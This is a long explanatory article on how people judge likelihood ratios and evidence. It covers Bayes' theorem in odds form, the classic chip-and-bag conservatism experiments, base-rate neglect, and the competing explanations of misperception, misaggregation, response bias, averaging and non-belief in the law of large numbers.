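# How well people judge likelihood ratios: conservatism, base-rate neglect and stated updates

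## What is a likelihood ratio, and how can a person's be measured?

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence is equally probable either way and gives no reason to change one's mind. A ratio of 10 favours the first hypothesis as strongly as a ratio of 1/10 favours the second. The further the ratio is from 1, the greater the evidence's diagnosticity, which is how strongly it separates the two hypotheses.

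In the 1960s psychologists began comparing people's judgments of evidence with the correct likelihood ratios, at first using bags of poker chips and imitation radar screens. The question of how well people judge evidence has since come up for doctors reading test results, forensic examiners, intelligence analysts and people who forecast the risks of artificial intelligence. In most of these cases nobody can look the probabilities up in a table. The psychologist Ward Edwards, who started much of this research at the University of Michigan, therefore used "probability" in a personal sense. *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems* (Edwards, 1966), a report for the US Air Force, defines your probability for an event as what you would pay now for a trustworthy promise of one dollar if the event happens. So a one-off event, such as a particular missile launch, can have a probability,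 and evidence about it can have a likelihood ratio.

### Bayes' theorem in odds form

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. For a hypothesis A and evidence E it reads P(A|E) = P(E|A) × P(A) / P(E), where the upright bar means "given". Writing the same line for a rival hypothesis B and dividing one by the other removes P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, which is usually hard to know. What remains is

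posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are one probability divided by another, so a 75% chance against a 25% chance gives odds of 3 to 1. The prior odds are the odds on A against B before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards.

A medical problem from Juslin, Nilsson and colleagues (2011) illustrates the rule. A disease affects 2% of people, and a test comes back positive for 96% of those who have it and 8% of those who do not. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is therefore 96/8, or 12. The prior odds are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio gives posterior odds of 12 to 49, which is a probability of about 20%. Although the test is quite good, a patient who tests positive is probably healthy because the disease is so rare.

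Only the ratio of 12 enters the calculation, so rates of 48% and 4% would have given the same answer. Edwards thought this was important in practice, because an expert may have no idea how probable an odd report was in absolute terms but still have a fair sense that it was three times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

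On this scale, evidence that favors neither A nor B scores zero, evidence for A scores above zero, and evidence for B scores below zero. The scores of several items can be added in any order, provided the items are independent of one another given which of A and B is true.

Edwards's best-known example appears in his 1968 essay *Conservatism in human information processing*. One bag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue ones, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. Someone flips a fair coin to choose a bag and draws 12 chips from it, putting each chip back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. How probable is it that they came from the mostly red bag?

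The probability of drawing a red chip is 7/3 times as high from the mostly red bag as from the other (0.7/0.3), and for a blue chip the ratio is 3/7. Each blue chip therefore cancels one red chip, which leaves four red chips and a ratio for the whole sample of (7/3)⁴, or about 30. The coin flip makes the prior odds even, so the posterior odds are also about 30 to 1. Bogomolny's *Bayesian Odds* gives a probability of 0.967 that the bag is the mostly red one.

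*Human Processing of Equivocal Information* (Edwards, 1965), an earlier Air Force report, gives the logarithm of the likelihood ratio as the number of red chips minus the number of blue, times log(7/3). For 8 red and 4 blue chips, that is 4 × 0.368, or 1.47, in base 10. A sample of 104 red and 100 blue chips would have exactly the same likelihood ratio, though it looks far less lopsided. Many people find it hard to believe that only the difference between the two counts matters, not the proportion.

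Experiments in the 1960s found that most people answer this problem with a probability near 0.7, which is odds of 7 to 3. Since the prior odds were even, that answer implies a likelihood ratio of only 2.3, when the true ratio is about 30. A single red chip has a likelihood ratio of exactly 7 to 3, so someone who answers 0.7 has updated on a surplus of four red chips only as much as one would justify. This fits Edwards's rule of thumb that people need two to five observations to change their opinion as much as one observation warrants.

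The same answer would be roughly right if the bags were 55% and 45% red. In one of the experiments in Edwards's 1965 report, students watched draws from 70–30 bags and gave probabilities that would have suited roughly 55–45 bags. Their responses were orderly, but they treated the draws as weaker evidence than they were.

### Weights for the evidence and for the prior

A more general equation lets researchers describe such answers without deciding in advance what causes them. *The Bayesian brain*, a textbook chapter on computational neuroscience, credits its form to the economist David Grether, who used it in 1980:

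log posterior odds = c × log likelihood ratio + d × log prior odds

A person in effect raises the likelihood ratio to a power c, the evidence weight, and the prior odds to a power d, the prior weight. Someone who follows Bayes' theorem has c = 1 and d = 1. Conservatism, moving one's opinion less than the theorem prescribes for the evidence, means that c is below 1. Base-rate neglect, giving the prior probability too little weight, means that d is below 1. For the person who answers 0.7 in the chip problem, c is log(7/3) divided by 4 × log(7/3), which is 0.25.

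That answer is no guide to d. With even prior odds the logarithm is zero, and zero times any weight is still zero. To learn anything about d an experimenter has to set problems with unequal priors, and there the two weights can pull in opposite directions. The disease problem, with a true ratio of 12 and prior odds of 1 to 49, gives these results for people with different weights:

| Evidence weight c | Prior weight d | Probability of disease | Likelihood ratio the answer implies |
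|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 12 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 7% | 3.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 63% | 84 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 33% | 24 |
| 1 | 0 | 92% | 588 |

The person in the fourth row gives both the evidence and the prior half the weight they deserve. They move from 2% to 33%, further than the 20% that Bayes' theorem supports, and so would seem to overreact to tests. How far a person's opinion moves is therefore a poor measure of how much weight they gave the evidence, unless the prior odds were even. The same person can also show both conservatism and base-rate neglect, although the two sound like opposites.

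A single answer is not enough to separate the two weights. An answer of 63% fits a person who gives the evidence its full weight and the prior half its proper weight, but it fits equally well a person who gives the prior its full weight and the evidence a weight of about 1.8. Researchers therefore give people many problems, vary the prior odds and the evidence separately, and fit c and d to all the answers.

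Estimates of both weights tend to be below 1, according to the review and meta-analysis of experiments in Benjamin's *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (2018). The meta-analysis in *The Bayesian brain* also finds both weights below 1, but the prior weight is so close to 1 that the chapter ignores the difference. These estimates come from tasks with urns and chips, where the experimenter tells people the relevant probabilities. People are rarely told these probabilities in real problems.

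### Three ways to measure a person's ratio

The methods so far infer a person's likelihood ratio from their answer about bags or diseases. More direct methods exist, and they may give a different number.

One way to measure a person's likelihood ratio is to ask how many times more probable the evidence is if A is true than if B is. The reply is a stated likelihood ratio. Lawrence Phillips, whose doctoral work forms part of Edwards's 1966 report, put such questions to editors of a student newspaper, six of whom completed the study. He chose 30 pairs of letters and asked each editor whether a pair had occurred more often at the beginnings or at the ends of words in the editor's own articles, and by what factor. The editors had to rely on their feel for the language, while Phillips got the right answers by having a computer count the pairs. For instance, "th" was about 12 times as common at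 the beginnings of words as at the ends.

Another way is to ask for the two likelihoods separately and divide. A doctor might say that 96% of patients with a disease would test positive and 8% of patients without it would, which gives a ratio of 12. This method asks for two numbers when only their ratio is needed, and the result is very sensitive to the smaller one. The doctor might as easily have said 4% as 8%, and the ratio would then have been 24.

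The last method is to infer the ratio from a change in the person's probability, without asking them to judge the evidence. The person gives one probability before seeing the evidence and another after it. The researcher converts both to odds and divides the later odds by the earlier to get an implied likelihood ratio. Phillips also used this method with the same editors. He told them to imagine a bag of word beginnings and a bag of word endings, drew ten letter pairs from one of the bags, and had them state their odds after every draw. Each change in the odds implied a ratio for the pair just drawn. Forty such sequences produced 400 implied ratios per editor, which Phillips averaged for each letter pair. The implied ratios were generally much closer to 1 than the ratios the editors had stated directly.

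The measurements can differ partly because of arithmetic. If a person's answers follow the equation with c and d, the implied ratio equals the likelihood ratio to the power c, multiplied by the prior odds to the power d − 1. It matches the ratio the person has in mind only when both weights are 1. The last column of the table shows how large the difference can be. For example, someone who knows that the test has a ratio of 12, but gives the rarity of the disease half the correct weight, produces an implied ratio of 84. Phillips made the same point about his own method, in which an implied ratio shows how a person reads a single item of evidence only if the person combines items correctly.

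The answer scale also affects the measured ratio. On a probability scale, a person who starts at even odds and won't go above 95% can't show an implied ratio greater than 19, however strong they think the evidence is. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found that people came nearest to Bayes' theorem when they marked odds on a logarithmic scale. Some apparent misjudgment of evidence is probably reluctance to write down large numbers.

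People may also change which hypotheses they are comparing. The chip problem has exactly two bags, but outside the laboratory the alternative to "the enemy is about to attack" is often just "something else is going on", and Edwards conceded that it is difficult to say how probable any observation would be under such a catch-all. A person may picture one alternative when stating a ratio and a different one when revising a probability, so the two numbers could differ even if both are reasonable.

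### Sharing ratios between people

If people judged likelihood ratios well, they could use each other's assessments of evidence without adopting each other's priors. Suppose one person thinks a claim 10% likely, another thinks it 50% likely, and they agree that a new piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 9. The first should move to 50% and the second to 90%.

Salamon and Rayhawk, in *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs*, recommend exchanging ratios for a related reason. They point out that the best combined estimate is sometimes more extreme than either person's opinion. Suppose you think a claim is 80% likely and I think it is 60% likely. If we both started at 50% and then saw separate, independent evidence, your ratio was 4 and mine was 1.5. These multiply to 6, so together we should believe the claim at 86%, rather than the 70% we would get by averaging. Had we both started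 at 20%, the same two opinions would combine to 96%. Had we both started at 90%, they would combine to 40%, since each of us must then have seen evidence against the claim. We therefore can't work out the combined estimate from our final opinions alone.

Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the pieces of evidence are related solely through the hypotheses being compared. Edwards gives the example of a Russian army that cancels all leave while Moscow recalls its diplomats from the United States. The two events tend to occur together, but only because a planned war would produce both, so an analyst may multiply their ratios. In a murder case, by contrast, a left-handed suspect and a blow struck from behind and to the left are stronger evidence together than the product of their separate ratios implies, so the investigator has to judge the second fact in light of the first. *Should we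 be using Likelihood Ratios in everyday conversation*, a post on an effective altruism forum, raises the same worry about correlated evidence. It proposes that people quote ratios as routinely as probabilities, practise them in a calibration game, and memorise typical values for common kinds of evidence, such as an experimental paper of a given quality.

All such schemes assume that people can judge the ratio. Someone who reported 2.3 for the twelve chips would be about thirteen times too low, and a colleague who had not seen the chips could not tell.

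## How did experiments show that people update too little?

In the first of these experiments, reported in *Conservatism in complex probabilistic inference* (Phillips, Hays and Edwards, 1966), five engineering students imagined they were watching the output of a computerised radar system. Dots on a round map with twelve sectors marked where the detected objects would land. The dots had four possible explanations: an enemy attack, friendly activity, a meteor shower, or an enemy attempt to fool the system. For each explanation, a display gave the probability that a dot would fall in each sector. The students also knew the prior probability of an attack. After every slide, they set four levers to show how probable each explanation now seemed, using intuition rather than calculation.

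Each student worked through 64 sequences of 15 slides, which took between 14 and 25 hours. Edwards later summarized the results by saying that students gave estimates between 0.50 and 0.75 when Bayes' theorem gave 0.95, and might say 0.15 when it gave 0.01. His fuller 1965 report describes one student who did very well with a single dot but got steadily worse as more dots arrived. Another moved his levers closer together as the evidence mounted, so he became less sure. Only one of the five students sometimes moved further than the theorem prescribes.

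This task may have been hard enough by itself to explain the poor results. The students had 48 likelihoods in front of them, and nobody had told them to multiply the likelihoods of successive dots. Phillips and Edwards therefore looked for the simplest task that still required Bayes' theorem.

### Chips drawn from bags

In an early version, also in the 1965 report, the experimenter had ten bags of 100 chips each. Some bags held mostly red chips and the rest mostly blue. He told a student how many bags of each kind there were and the exact proportions inside them. He then picked one bag and showed the student 20 draws from it, replacing each chip before the next draw. After every draw, the student gave new probabilities for the two kinds of bag. Five students did this 24 times each and never learned which kind of bag he had picked.

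The simpler task did not make students much bolder. In Phillips and Edwards's *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, one colour was sometimes ahead by as many as 25 chips, which is enough to take a probability from 0.5 to above 0.9999, but students still answered between 0.80 and 0.90. If the bags were 60% and 40% red, the correct odds were about 25,000 to 1, while the students' odds were between 4 to 1 and 9 to 1, which a lead of about four or five chips would have justified.

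To compare performance across bags, the researchers divided the logarithm of the likelihood ratio that a student's answers implied by the logarithm of the correct one. This accuracy ratio equals the evidence weight c when the prior odds are even. In a group of 12 students who marked their odds on a logarithmic scale, the accuracy ratio depended heavily on what was in the bags. The last column below converts the accuracy ratio back into the likelihood ratio that the students in effect gave to one chip.

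| Bags | Correct likelihood ratio of one chip | Accuracy ratio | Likelihood ratio the students acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55–45 | 1.22 | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| 70–30 | 2.33 | 0.52 | 1.55 |
| 85–15 | 5.67 | 0.32 | 1.74 |

A chip from the 85–15 bags is far stronger evidence than a chip from the 55–45 bags, but the students treated the two as not very different. As a result they overreacted to the weakest evidence and underreacted to the rest. Another experiment in the 1965 report had a similar outcome: when the data barely distinguished the hypotheses, students' probabilities were usually more extreme than the correct ones. So the claim that people update too little holds for evidence of moderate strength or more, and for very weak evidence it can be the wrong way round. (More recent experiments have tested weak evidence directly, and a later section covers them.)

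Group averages can also make people's judgments look more accurate than they were. The six newspaper editors in Phillips's letter-pair study practised on bags of chips first, and their average accuracy ratios were 0.89, 0.99 and 0.72 for the same three kinds of bag. The 0.99, for the 70–30 bags, was near perfect only because one editor's ratio of 2.27 offset the other five, which were all between 0.38 and 0.89.

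### Payoffs and scales

To test whether the students simply had no reason to try harder, Phillips and Edwards paid some of them according to the probability they had given to the correct bag. A linear scheme, in which a student who gave the correct bag 0.75 earns 75 cents, rewards exaggeration. Someone who thinks a bag is 70% likely can expect 58 cents for saying so and 70 cents for claiming to be certain. Under logarithmic and quadratic schemes, an honest answer earns the most on average, but a confident error can be heavily penalised. Under the logarithmic scheme that Phillips used when his editors practised, even odds earned nothing and near-certainty about the right bag earned 100 points, while odds of 29,000 to 1 on the wrong bag would have lost 1,382.

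Students working for money learned more during the experiment and differed less from one another. They were less conservative under the logarithmic scheme than under the quadratic one. The linear scheme produced the answers closest to Bayes' theorem, but many of its answers were too high. Because that scheme rewards exaggeration, it is hard to tell how much of the apparent improvement came from better judgment.

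The way people gave their answers also affected how much they updated. In an experiment with 70–30 bags in Edwards's 1965 report, five students divided 100 washers between two pegs to show their probabilities, five stated odds aloud, and five moved a pointer along a logarithmic scale of odds. The students with washers had evidence weights between about 0.15 and 0.31, while the weight was 0.31 for the group that spoke its odds and 0.35 for the pointer group. By the third draw, the two odds groups were 43% and 60% more accurate than the washer group, but by the twentieth they were only 22% and 24% more accurate.

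In a study included in Edwards's 1966 report, Andries Sanders used a kind of auction and obtained estimates closer to Bayes' theorem. Students saw a sample of chips and bid for a ticket that would pay 100 points if the sample came from the mostly red one of two urns. The rules made it best for students to bid exactly the probability they gave to that urn. Average accuracy ratios were between 0.63 and 1.16, depending on how many more chips of one colour than the other were in the sample. Edwards liked the method but thought it was hard for students to understand, and he suspected that they might have become more conservative with practice.

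Feedback can eliminate conservatism. Benjamin describes an experiment by Donnell and DuCharme in which people were told the correct probability after each of 60 problems. They stopped underreacting, and almost all the improvement came in the first ten problems. But when they moved on to a kind of problem that untrained people tend to get right, they overreacted. They had apparently learned to give more extreme numbers rather than to judge evidence better.

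### Pooling the experiments

Many of these groups had only five or six members. Benjamin's meta-analysis draws on 16 papers and includes only problems with two hypotheses and two kinds of signal, such as red and blue chips. The bags must mirror each other, as 70–30 and 30–70 bags do. The paper must also report the participants' mean or median answer and everything needed to work out the correct one.

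Benjamin estimates c using only the problems with even prior odds. He plots the logarithm of the odds participants gave against the logarithm of the correct odds and fits a straight line, whose slope is c.

The slope, c, is 0.20 for problems in which people saw the whole sample at once and 0.38 in experiments that paid people for accuracy. A person with a c of 0.20 treats a likelihood ratio of 100 as if it were about 2.5, and a person with a c of 0.38 treats it as if it were about 6.

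People do much better with a single draw, where c averages 0.70 over 16 problems, or 0.86 over the seven that came with payment. For one chip from a 70–30 bag, these averages correspond to using a likelihood ratio of 1.8 or 2.1 instead of the correct 2.3, which is a fairly small error.

The most extreme points have the most influence on a fitted line, and here those are the problems with overwhelming evidence, where people fall furthest short. So 0.20 isn't the usual discount on a piece of evidence. The average c also doesn't decline smoothly from one draw to many. For samples of two to six draws, it rises and falls between 0.52 and 1.06.

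### Why larger samples produce more conservatism

Benjamin found nine papers that varied only the sample size. In all nine, people were more conservative with larger samples. The clearest example comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who in 1972 asked people about two large decks of cards. In one deck, two thirds of the cards bore one mark and a third bore another, and in the other deck the proportions were reversed. Somebody had picked a deck at random and drawn some cards from it, and two thirds of the cards drawn had the first mark. People judged how probable it was that the cards came from the first deck. Different groups saw samples of different sizes. The last column gives the evidence weight that each median answer implies.

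| Cards drawn | Correct probability | Median answer | Evidence weight c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (4 against 2) | 80% | 68% | 0.54 |
| 12 (8 against 4) | 94% | 70% | 0.31 |
| 60 (40 against 20) | 99.9999% | 70% | 0.06 |

The median answer is barely different in the first and last rows, although the evidence is far stronger in the last. Almost all of the fall in c comes from the change in the correct answer.

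Kahneman and Tversky's explanation was that people go by the proportion of cards in the sample, which was two thirds each time. As with Edwards's chips, only the difference between the two counts should matter, and it rose from 2 to 4 to 20. If people go mainly by the proportion, they will always seem more conservative when a larger sample has the same proportion. Jonathan Evans and a colleague, Dusoir, asked students whether 8 heads in 10 tosses or 70 heads in 100 was better evidence that a coin favours heads. In questions like this one, more than two thirds of the students chose the sample with the higher proportion, although here the larger sample has 40 more heads than tails and the smaller has only 6 more.

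The card problem is an extreme case, because the median answer did not change with sample size or the make-up of the decks. When five sixths of the first deck had the first mark, the median was still 70% in matching problems. In other experiments, people take some account of both. Benjamin splits the difference between the counts into two factors, the sample size and the difference as a share of the sample, and measures how much weight people give each. Under Bayes' theorem, both weights are 1. In the pooled data, the weight is 0.85 for the share and 0.41 for the sample size.

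Edwards's 1965 report describes what seems to be the same habit. The students in the washer-and-pointer experiment also had a session with 60–40 bags, and seven of the ten who were giving odds reported the ratio of red to blue chips they had seen. The experimenters attributed this to confusion and left the session out of their analysis. But someone who does this with 8 red chips and 4 blue will say 2 to 1, or 67%, which is close to the usual answer to Edwards's twelve-chip problem.

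Phillips and Edwards's result fits less well, because they found that conservatism stayed constant as the chips accumulated. Their students saw the chips one at a time and revised a running estimate, so they may never have thought of the chips as one large sample. However, Benjamin cites four other experiments with draws in sequence, including the radar task, and all four found more conservatism in longer sequences. The way the draws are grouped does seem to matter. In a study by Shu and Wu, people who saw ten signals one at a time ended with a different probability from people who saw the same ten in twos or fives, though the correct answer was the same.

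### Are bags of chips a fair test?

Winkler and Murphy, in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results*, argue that conservatism in experiments with chips drawn from a bag may come from a habit that is sensible outside the laboratory. Real items of evidence often overlap. For instance, two newspaper reports that rely on one source provide less evidence than two independent reports. Real sources can also be unreliable, circumstances can change while the evidence is coming in, and most evidence is weak. A person used to these conditions might discount the tenth chip as partly repeating earlier evidence, and the experimenter would record that as an error.

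Winkler and Murphy point to experiments with unreliable reports, overlapping evidence or bags whose contents changed, in which people were often less conservative or not conservative at all. This supports their argument less than it seems to, because an unreliable report is weaker evidence and so the correct answer is less extreme. People who gave much the same answers as before would look less conservative even though their judgment hadn't improved. Winkler and Murphy also concede that most of these experiments were still variations on bags of chips.

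Harold Dale tested a more lifelike task, which Edwards's 1966 report describes. Half of his 64 students played an intelligence officer whose unit was about to be attacked from the front, on the flank, by parachute or in a pincer movement. Reports arrived on cards, either from an agent watching a road and an airfield or from equipment that detected enemy radios. Charts showed how common each kind of report would be before each form of attack. After each of 60 reports, the students redistributed 100 washers over four pegs. The other half worked with the same numbers but a less lifelike story, in which coloured or striped matchsticks came from one of four urns.

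The military story made almost no difference. After 60 reports, the correct probability of the best-supported hypothesis was above 0.999, but the students' average was 0.73 with the military story and 0.71 with the matchsticks. Of the 64 students, 63 gave that hypothesis the highest probability, and 13 put every washer on it. But many had no sense of how far to adjust their estimates. One student had reached 0.38 when the correct figure was 0.98, and remarked, "Getting mighty high!" Another, a mathematician who planned to specialise in statistics, worked carefully by hand but added the prior probabilities to the likelihoods instead of multiplying them.

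Some of the students' comments support Winkler and Murphy. One held back because he thought a real enemy would not give such a clear picture of his movements. Others seemed to be waiting for more reports before committing themselves, and Dale thought they might have gone further if he had told them no more were coming. For these students, the washers either understated their beliefs or reflected reasonable doubt about the charts. Dale's task was also realistic mainly in its story, because the students could read every likelihood off a chart, which is rarely possible in real intelligence work.

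Phillips's editors had no such chart for their letter pairs, and in that respect their task was closer to ordinary life. They did much worse with the letters than with the chips, though they should have done better if conservatism came only from the strangeness of chips and bags. Their accuracy ratios were 0.29 for sequences of word beginnings and 0.08 for word endings, compared with an average of at least 0.72 for the chips. The letters were harder in other ways, with 30 possible pairs instead of two colours. The draws were also still independent, so a habit of discounting overlapping evidence could have lowered the ratios here too.

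## Why do people update too little?

Suppose someone sees eight red chips and four blue ones and puts the probability that they came from the mostly red bag at 0.7, when Bayes' theorem gives 0.97. They may have underestimated the evidence from each chip, which psychologists call misperception. If they thought a red chip was only 1.24 times as probable from the mostly red bag as from the other, when the correct figure is 2.33, the surplus of four red chips would give odds of 7 to 3, or a probability of 0.7. They may instead have judged each chip correctly but failed to multiply the ratios together, which is called misaggregation. Or they may have privately reached odds of about 30 to 1 and been reluctant to report such an extreme number, which is called response bias.

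The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | One item of evidence | Long sequence | Extreme odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misperception | Too little movement | Too little movement for every item | No special difficulty |
| Misaggregation | Correct, at least from even prior odds | Answers fall further short as items accumulate | Difficulty only if many items led there |
| Response bias | Correct unless the item is very strong | Correct until the odds become large | Too little movement, whether one item or many led there |

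How much we can trust a stated likelihood ratio depends on what causes conservatism. If the only problem is misaggregation, an expert's ratio for a single piece of evidence is sound, and a computer can multiply the ratios. If the problem is misperception, the ratios are already too close to 1, and multiplying ten of them compounds the error. If the problem is response bias, a stated ratio of 3 is probably what the expert believes, but one of 50 might stand for something much larger.

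### The early evidence

*A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference* (Du Charme, 1969) reviews the evidence for both misperception and misaggregation available by the late 1960s. Several experimenters had asked people how probable various samples were under each hypothesis. People gave too much probability to unlikely samples and too little to likely ones, so the ratios between their estimates were too close to 1. Their judgments of the hypotheses were then roughly what Bayes' theorem gives for those mistaken estimates. This suggested misperception, but Edwards objected that people had judged whole samples rather than single chips, and judging a sample of several chips already requires combining the evidence from each chip.

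Benjamin describes a better test of misperception, in which Lee Roy Beach showed people single cards with letters on them from a red deck or a green deck. For one group, the letter F had a probability of 3% in the red deck and 6% in the green. For another group, the figures were 16% and 32%. The likelihood ratio was 2 in both cases, but people updated less when the letters were rare in both decks. They seem to have discounted an observation for being rare, though only the ratio matters.

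As evidence for misaggregation, Du Charme lists eight studies in which people judged both the likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence and the final odds. In all eight, multiplying a person's ratios gave a better answer than the final odds that person stated. The tasks included military simulations, medical diagnosis and abstract laboratory problems. University of Michigan researchers wrote in *Progress Report No. 3* that they were well on their way to establishing the misaggregation theory.

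Du Charme, a doctoral student at Michigan, doubted both theories because neither explains why people should err towards caution. Someone who misreads or miscombines evidence could just as easily overshoot. Several experiments had also found that people responded almost correctly to the first item in a sequence. This counts against misperception, because the first chip is as hard to read as the fifth. It counts less against misaggregation, because the prior odds in those experiments were even, so combining them with the first likelihood ratio only meant multiplying it by 1.

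### Du Charme's heights and fish

To test response bias, Du Charme gave 26 male students sequences of one to seven heights and asked whether they came from American men or American women. He took the average height as 68.2 inches for men and 63.0 inches for women, with a standard deviation of 2.64 inches for each. A height equal to the average for one sex had a likelihood ratio of about 7.4 in favour of that sex, and very tall or very short heights were much stronger evidence. After each height, the students gave their odds by setting a lever on a logarithmic scale that went up to a million to one.

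Starting from even prior odds, the typical student's answers were close to Bayes' theorem when the correct odds were no more than about 10 to 1 either way, but fell far short beyond that. Accuracy depended on how large the correct odds were, and it made little difference whether one height or several had produced them. When a single height justified odds of about 7,700 to 1, the median answer was 40 to 1. When three heights together justified about 10,900 to 1, it was 22 to 1. So people can badly underrate a single item if it is strong enough and can combine several weak items well, neither of which pure misaggregation predicts.

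Du Charme also arranged for the same height to appear in one sequence when the odds were low and in another when they were high. A student whose only error was misreading the height should have misread it equally in both places, but the implied likelihood ratio was 1.47 times as large when the odds were low. Over six items, a difference of that size would change the final odds by a factor of ten. Du Charme thought this result counted against misaggregation too, but people who miscombine evidence by averaging it with their existing opinion will also move less when that opinion is already strong.

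The last part of the experiment complicates the response bias explanation. Du Charme changed the prior odds to 2, 5, 10 or 100 to 1 by telling students how many chips of each colour were in the bag that decided which sex he would sample. Students who started from 100 to 1 revised their odds well until they reached nearly 1,000 to 1, although a simple dislike of large numbers should have made them do badly. Those who started from 10 to 1 revised well until about 100 to 1. Students seemed reluctant to move more than about a factor of ten from their starting odds. Partly because of what they told him afterwards, Du Charme tentatively concluded that the centre of their response bias shifts with the starting odds. But he admitted that the results would also fit a limit on how much total evidence people can absorb.

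He then repeated the study with 29 students, using the lengths of fish from invented species, to check whether familiarity with human heights had helped. The fish populations overlapped to different degrees, so the likelihood ratio for a fish of average length for its species ranged from about 1.6 to about 46. The students' answers followed much the same curve in every condition and were again roughly accurate up to 10 to 1.

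### Averaging instead of multiplying

Gloria Wheeler and Ward Edwards also used evidence from normally distributed populations, but their main finding was that misaggregation explains conservatism (*Misaggregation Explains Conservative Inference About Normally Distributed Populations*, 1975). Eils, Seaver and Edwards wrote in *Developing the Technology of Probabilistic Inference* (1977) that the 1975 report showed that misperception plays little if any part in conservatism, and that it refuted some of Du Charme's findings. Edwards was an author of both reports, so this is not an independent assessment. Wheeler and Edwards still thought that misperception, misaggregation and response bias probably all contribute.

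Eils and colleagues ran their own experiments with sticks painted partly yellow and partly blue. The sticks came from one of two populations, with average yellow lengths of 4.05 and 2.45 inches and a standard deviation of 1 inch. Twenty students saw sequences of four sticks. Half gave their total certainty after each stick, in the usual way. The other half gave the average certainty that the sticks justified, which the researchers then multiplied, on a logarithmic scale, by the number of sticks.

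The first group was extremely conservative, with a mean evidence weight of 0.28. The averaging group's mean weight was 1.26, so its answers were somewhat too extreme. In a follow-up with 90 students, another group judged the likelihood ratio of each stick separately. The mean weights were 1.36 for single sticks, 1.37 for averages and 0.37 for totals. Students overstated the ratios for single sticks, so seeing each stick as too weak does not explain the low totals here.

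The researchers noted that averaging could have helped because it may come more naturally than multiplying and because it never requires an extreme answer. The result therefore fits response bias as well as misaggregation. However, response bias is a poor explanation for a shortfall this large. A typical sequence of four sticks in the first experiment justifies odds of about 170 to 1. A weight of 0.28 reduces that to about 4 to 1, which Du Charme's students had no difficulty giving.

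Lola Lopes developed the averaging idea further in *Averaging Rules and Adjustment Processes* (1981), which proposes that people compare each new piece of evidence with their current opinion and shift the opinion part of the way towards it. The result behaves like a weighted average, though people need not calculate one. It is conservative because several independent pieces of evidence that agree should produce a more extreme opinion than any one of them would alone, but an average cannot be more extreme than the most extreme item in it.

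This account predicts that people will sometimes update in the wrong direction, as well as by the wrong amount. Suppose the bags are 70–30 and someone sees seven red chips and one blue, then a new sample of five red and three blue. The second sample has a likelihood ratio of about 5.4 for the mostly red bag, so it should multiply the odds on that bag by about 5.4. But a person who averages will become less confident, because the second sample is weaker than the first. Lopes tested this with 80 students who judged samples of parts from milling machines, and found such errors. James Shanteau had already found that neutral evidence, with a ratio of 1, pulls people back towards even odds when it should leave their odds unchanged. Reluctance to report large numbers can't explain why someone lowers their odds after seeing favourable evidence.

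Lopes's experiments also produced evidence of misperception. In one, a working machine made half its parts slightly too large, and a broken one made 75% too large. A sample with three large parts and seven small ones favours a working machine by a likelihood ratio of about 38, while a sample with five of each favours it by only about 4. But 23 of the 41 students treated the even split as the strongest evidence that the machine was working. They seem to have judged how closely the sample resembled a working machine's usual output, rather than how much more probable it was from a working machine than from a broken one.

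### Wrong beliefs about samples

Later researchers looked for an error that would account for people's trouble with whole samples. Under the law of large numbers, the proportion in a large random sample is very likely to be close to the true rate. People in an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky did not seem to believe this. They thought a fair coin had about a one in five chance of coming up heads 45% to 55% of the time, whether it was tossed 10, 100 or 1,000 times. The correct chance is about one in four for 10 tosses and almost 100% for 1,000.

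Benjamin, Rabin and Raymond (2013) use this mistake to explain conservatism in *A Model of Non-Belief in the Law of Large Numbers*. In their model, people know the true rate but expect each sample to behave as if it had a slightly different one. If a bag is 70% red, they might expect one sample to behave as if the bag were 60% red and another as if it were 80% red. They then apply Bayes' theorem correctly to these mistaken expectations. They update too little on a large surplus of red chips because they overestimate how likely the other bag was to produce it.

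The model uses a beta distribution, a standard curve for uncertain proportions, to describe how far people expect these sample rates to spread around the true one. The smaller the parameter ψ, the wider the spread. Benjamin and colleagues estimate from earlier experiments that ψ is between 7 and 15. With ψ at 10, the likelihood ratio for eight red and four blue chips falls from 30 to about 4.8, which gives a probability of 83%. This explains much, but not all, of the gap between the correct 97% and the usual answer of about 70%.

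Under this model, people never become certain, however much evidence they see. With 60–40 bags and even prior odds, an unlimited number of chips would make them only 69% sure of the right bag, which is what Bayes' theorem gives for six chips of one colour and four of the other. If they started with odds of more than 2.25 to 1 on the wrong bag, they would go on favouring it forever. With 80–20 bags the limit is 99.98%, so the mistake matters most when the hypotheses are similar.

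The model explains why conservatism increases with sample size and why people do much better with a single draw. But it predicts that they will judge a single draw perfectly, and they are somewhat conservative even then. Du Charme's students greatly underrated the evidence from a single height when it was extreme. When evidence arrives piece by piece, the model's prediction depends on whether people pool it. Someone who updates separately after each chip would make no error, while someone who treats all the chips so far as one sample would become increasingly conservative.

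### Random error

People might also look conservative on average without consistently underreacting. Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu explored this possibility in a 1994 article on how random error can produce overconfidence and underconfidence in the same judgments.

Averaging people's probabilities can make symmetrical errors in their odds look like conservatism. Suppose the correct odds are 30 to 1, or 96.8%, and people's answers are equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. Half of them say 300 to 1, or 99.7%, and the other half say 3 to 1, or 75%. Their average probability is about 87%, which is odds of only 7 to 1. The average is too low because a probability near 100% has far more room to fall than to rise. A researcher who looks only at the people who said 99.7% will find overconfidence instead.

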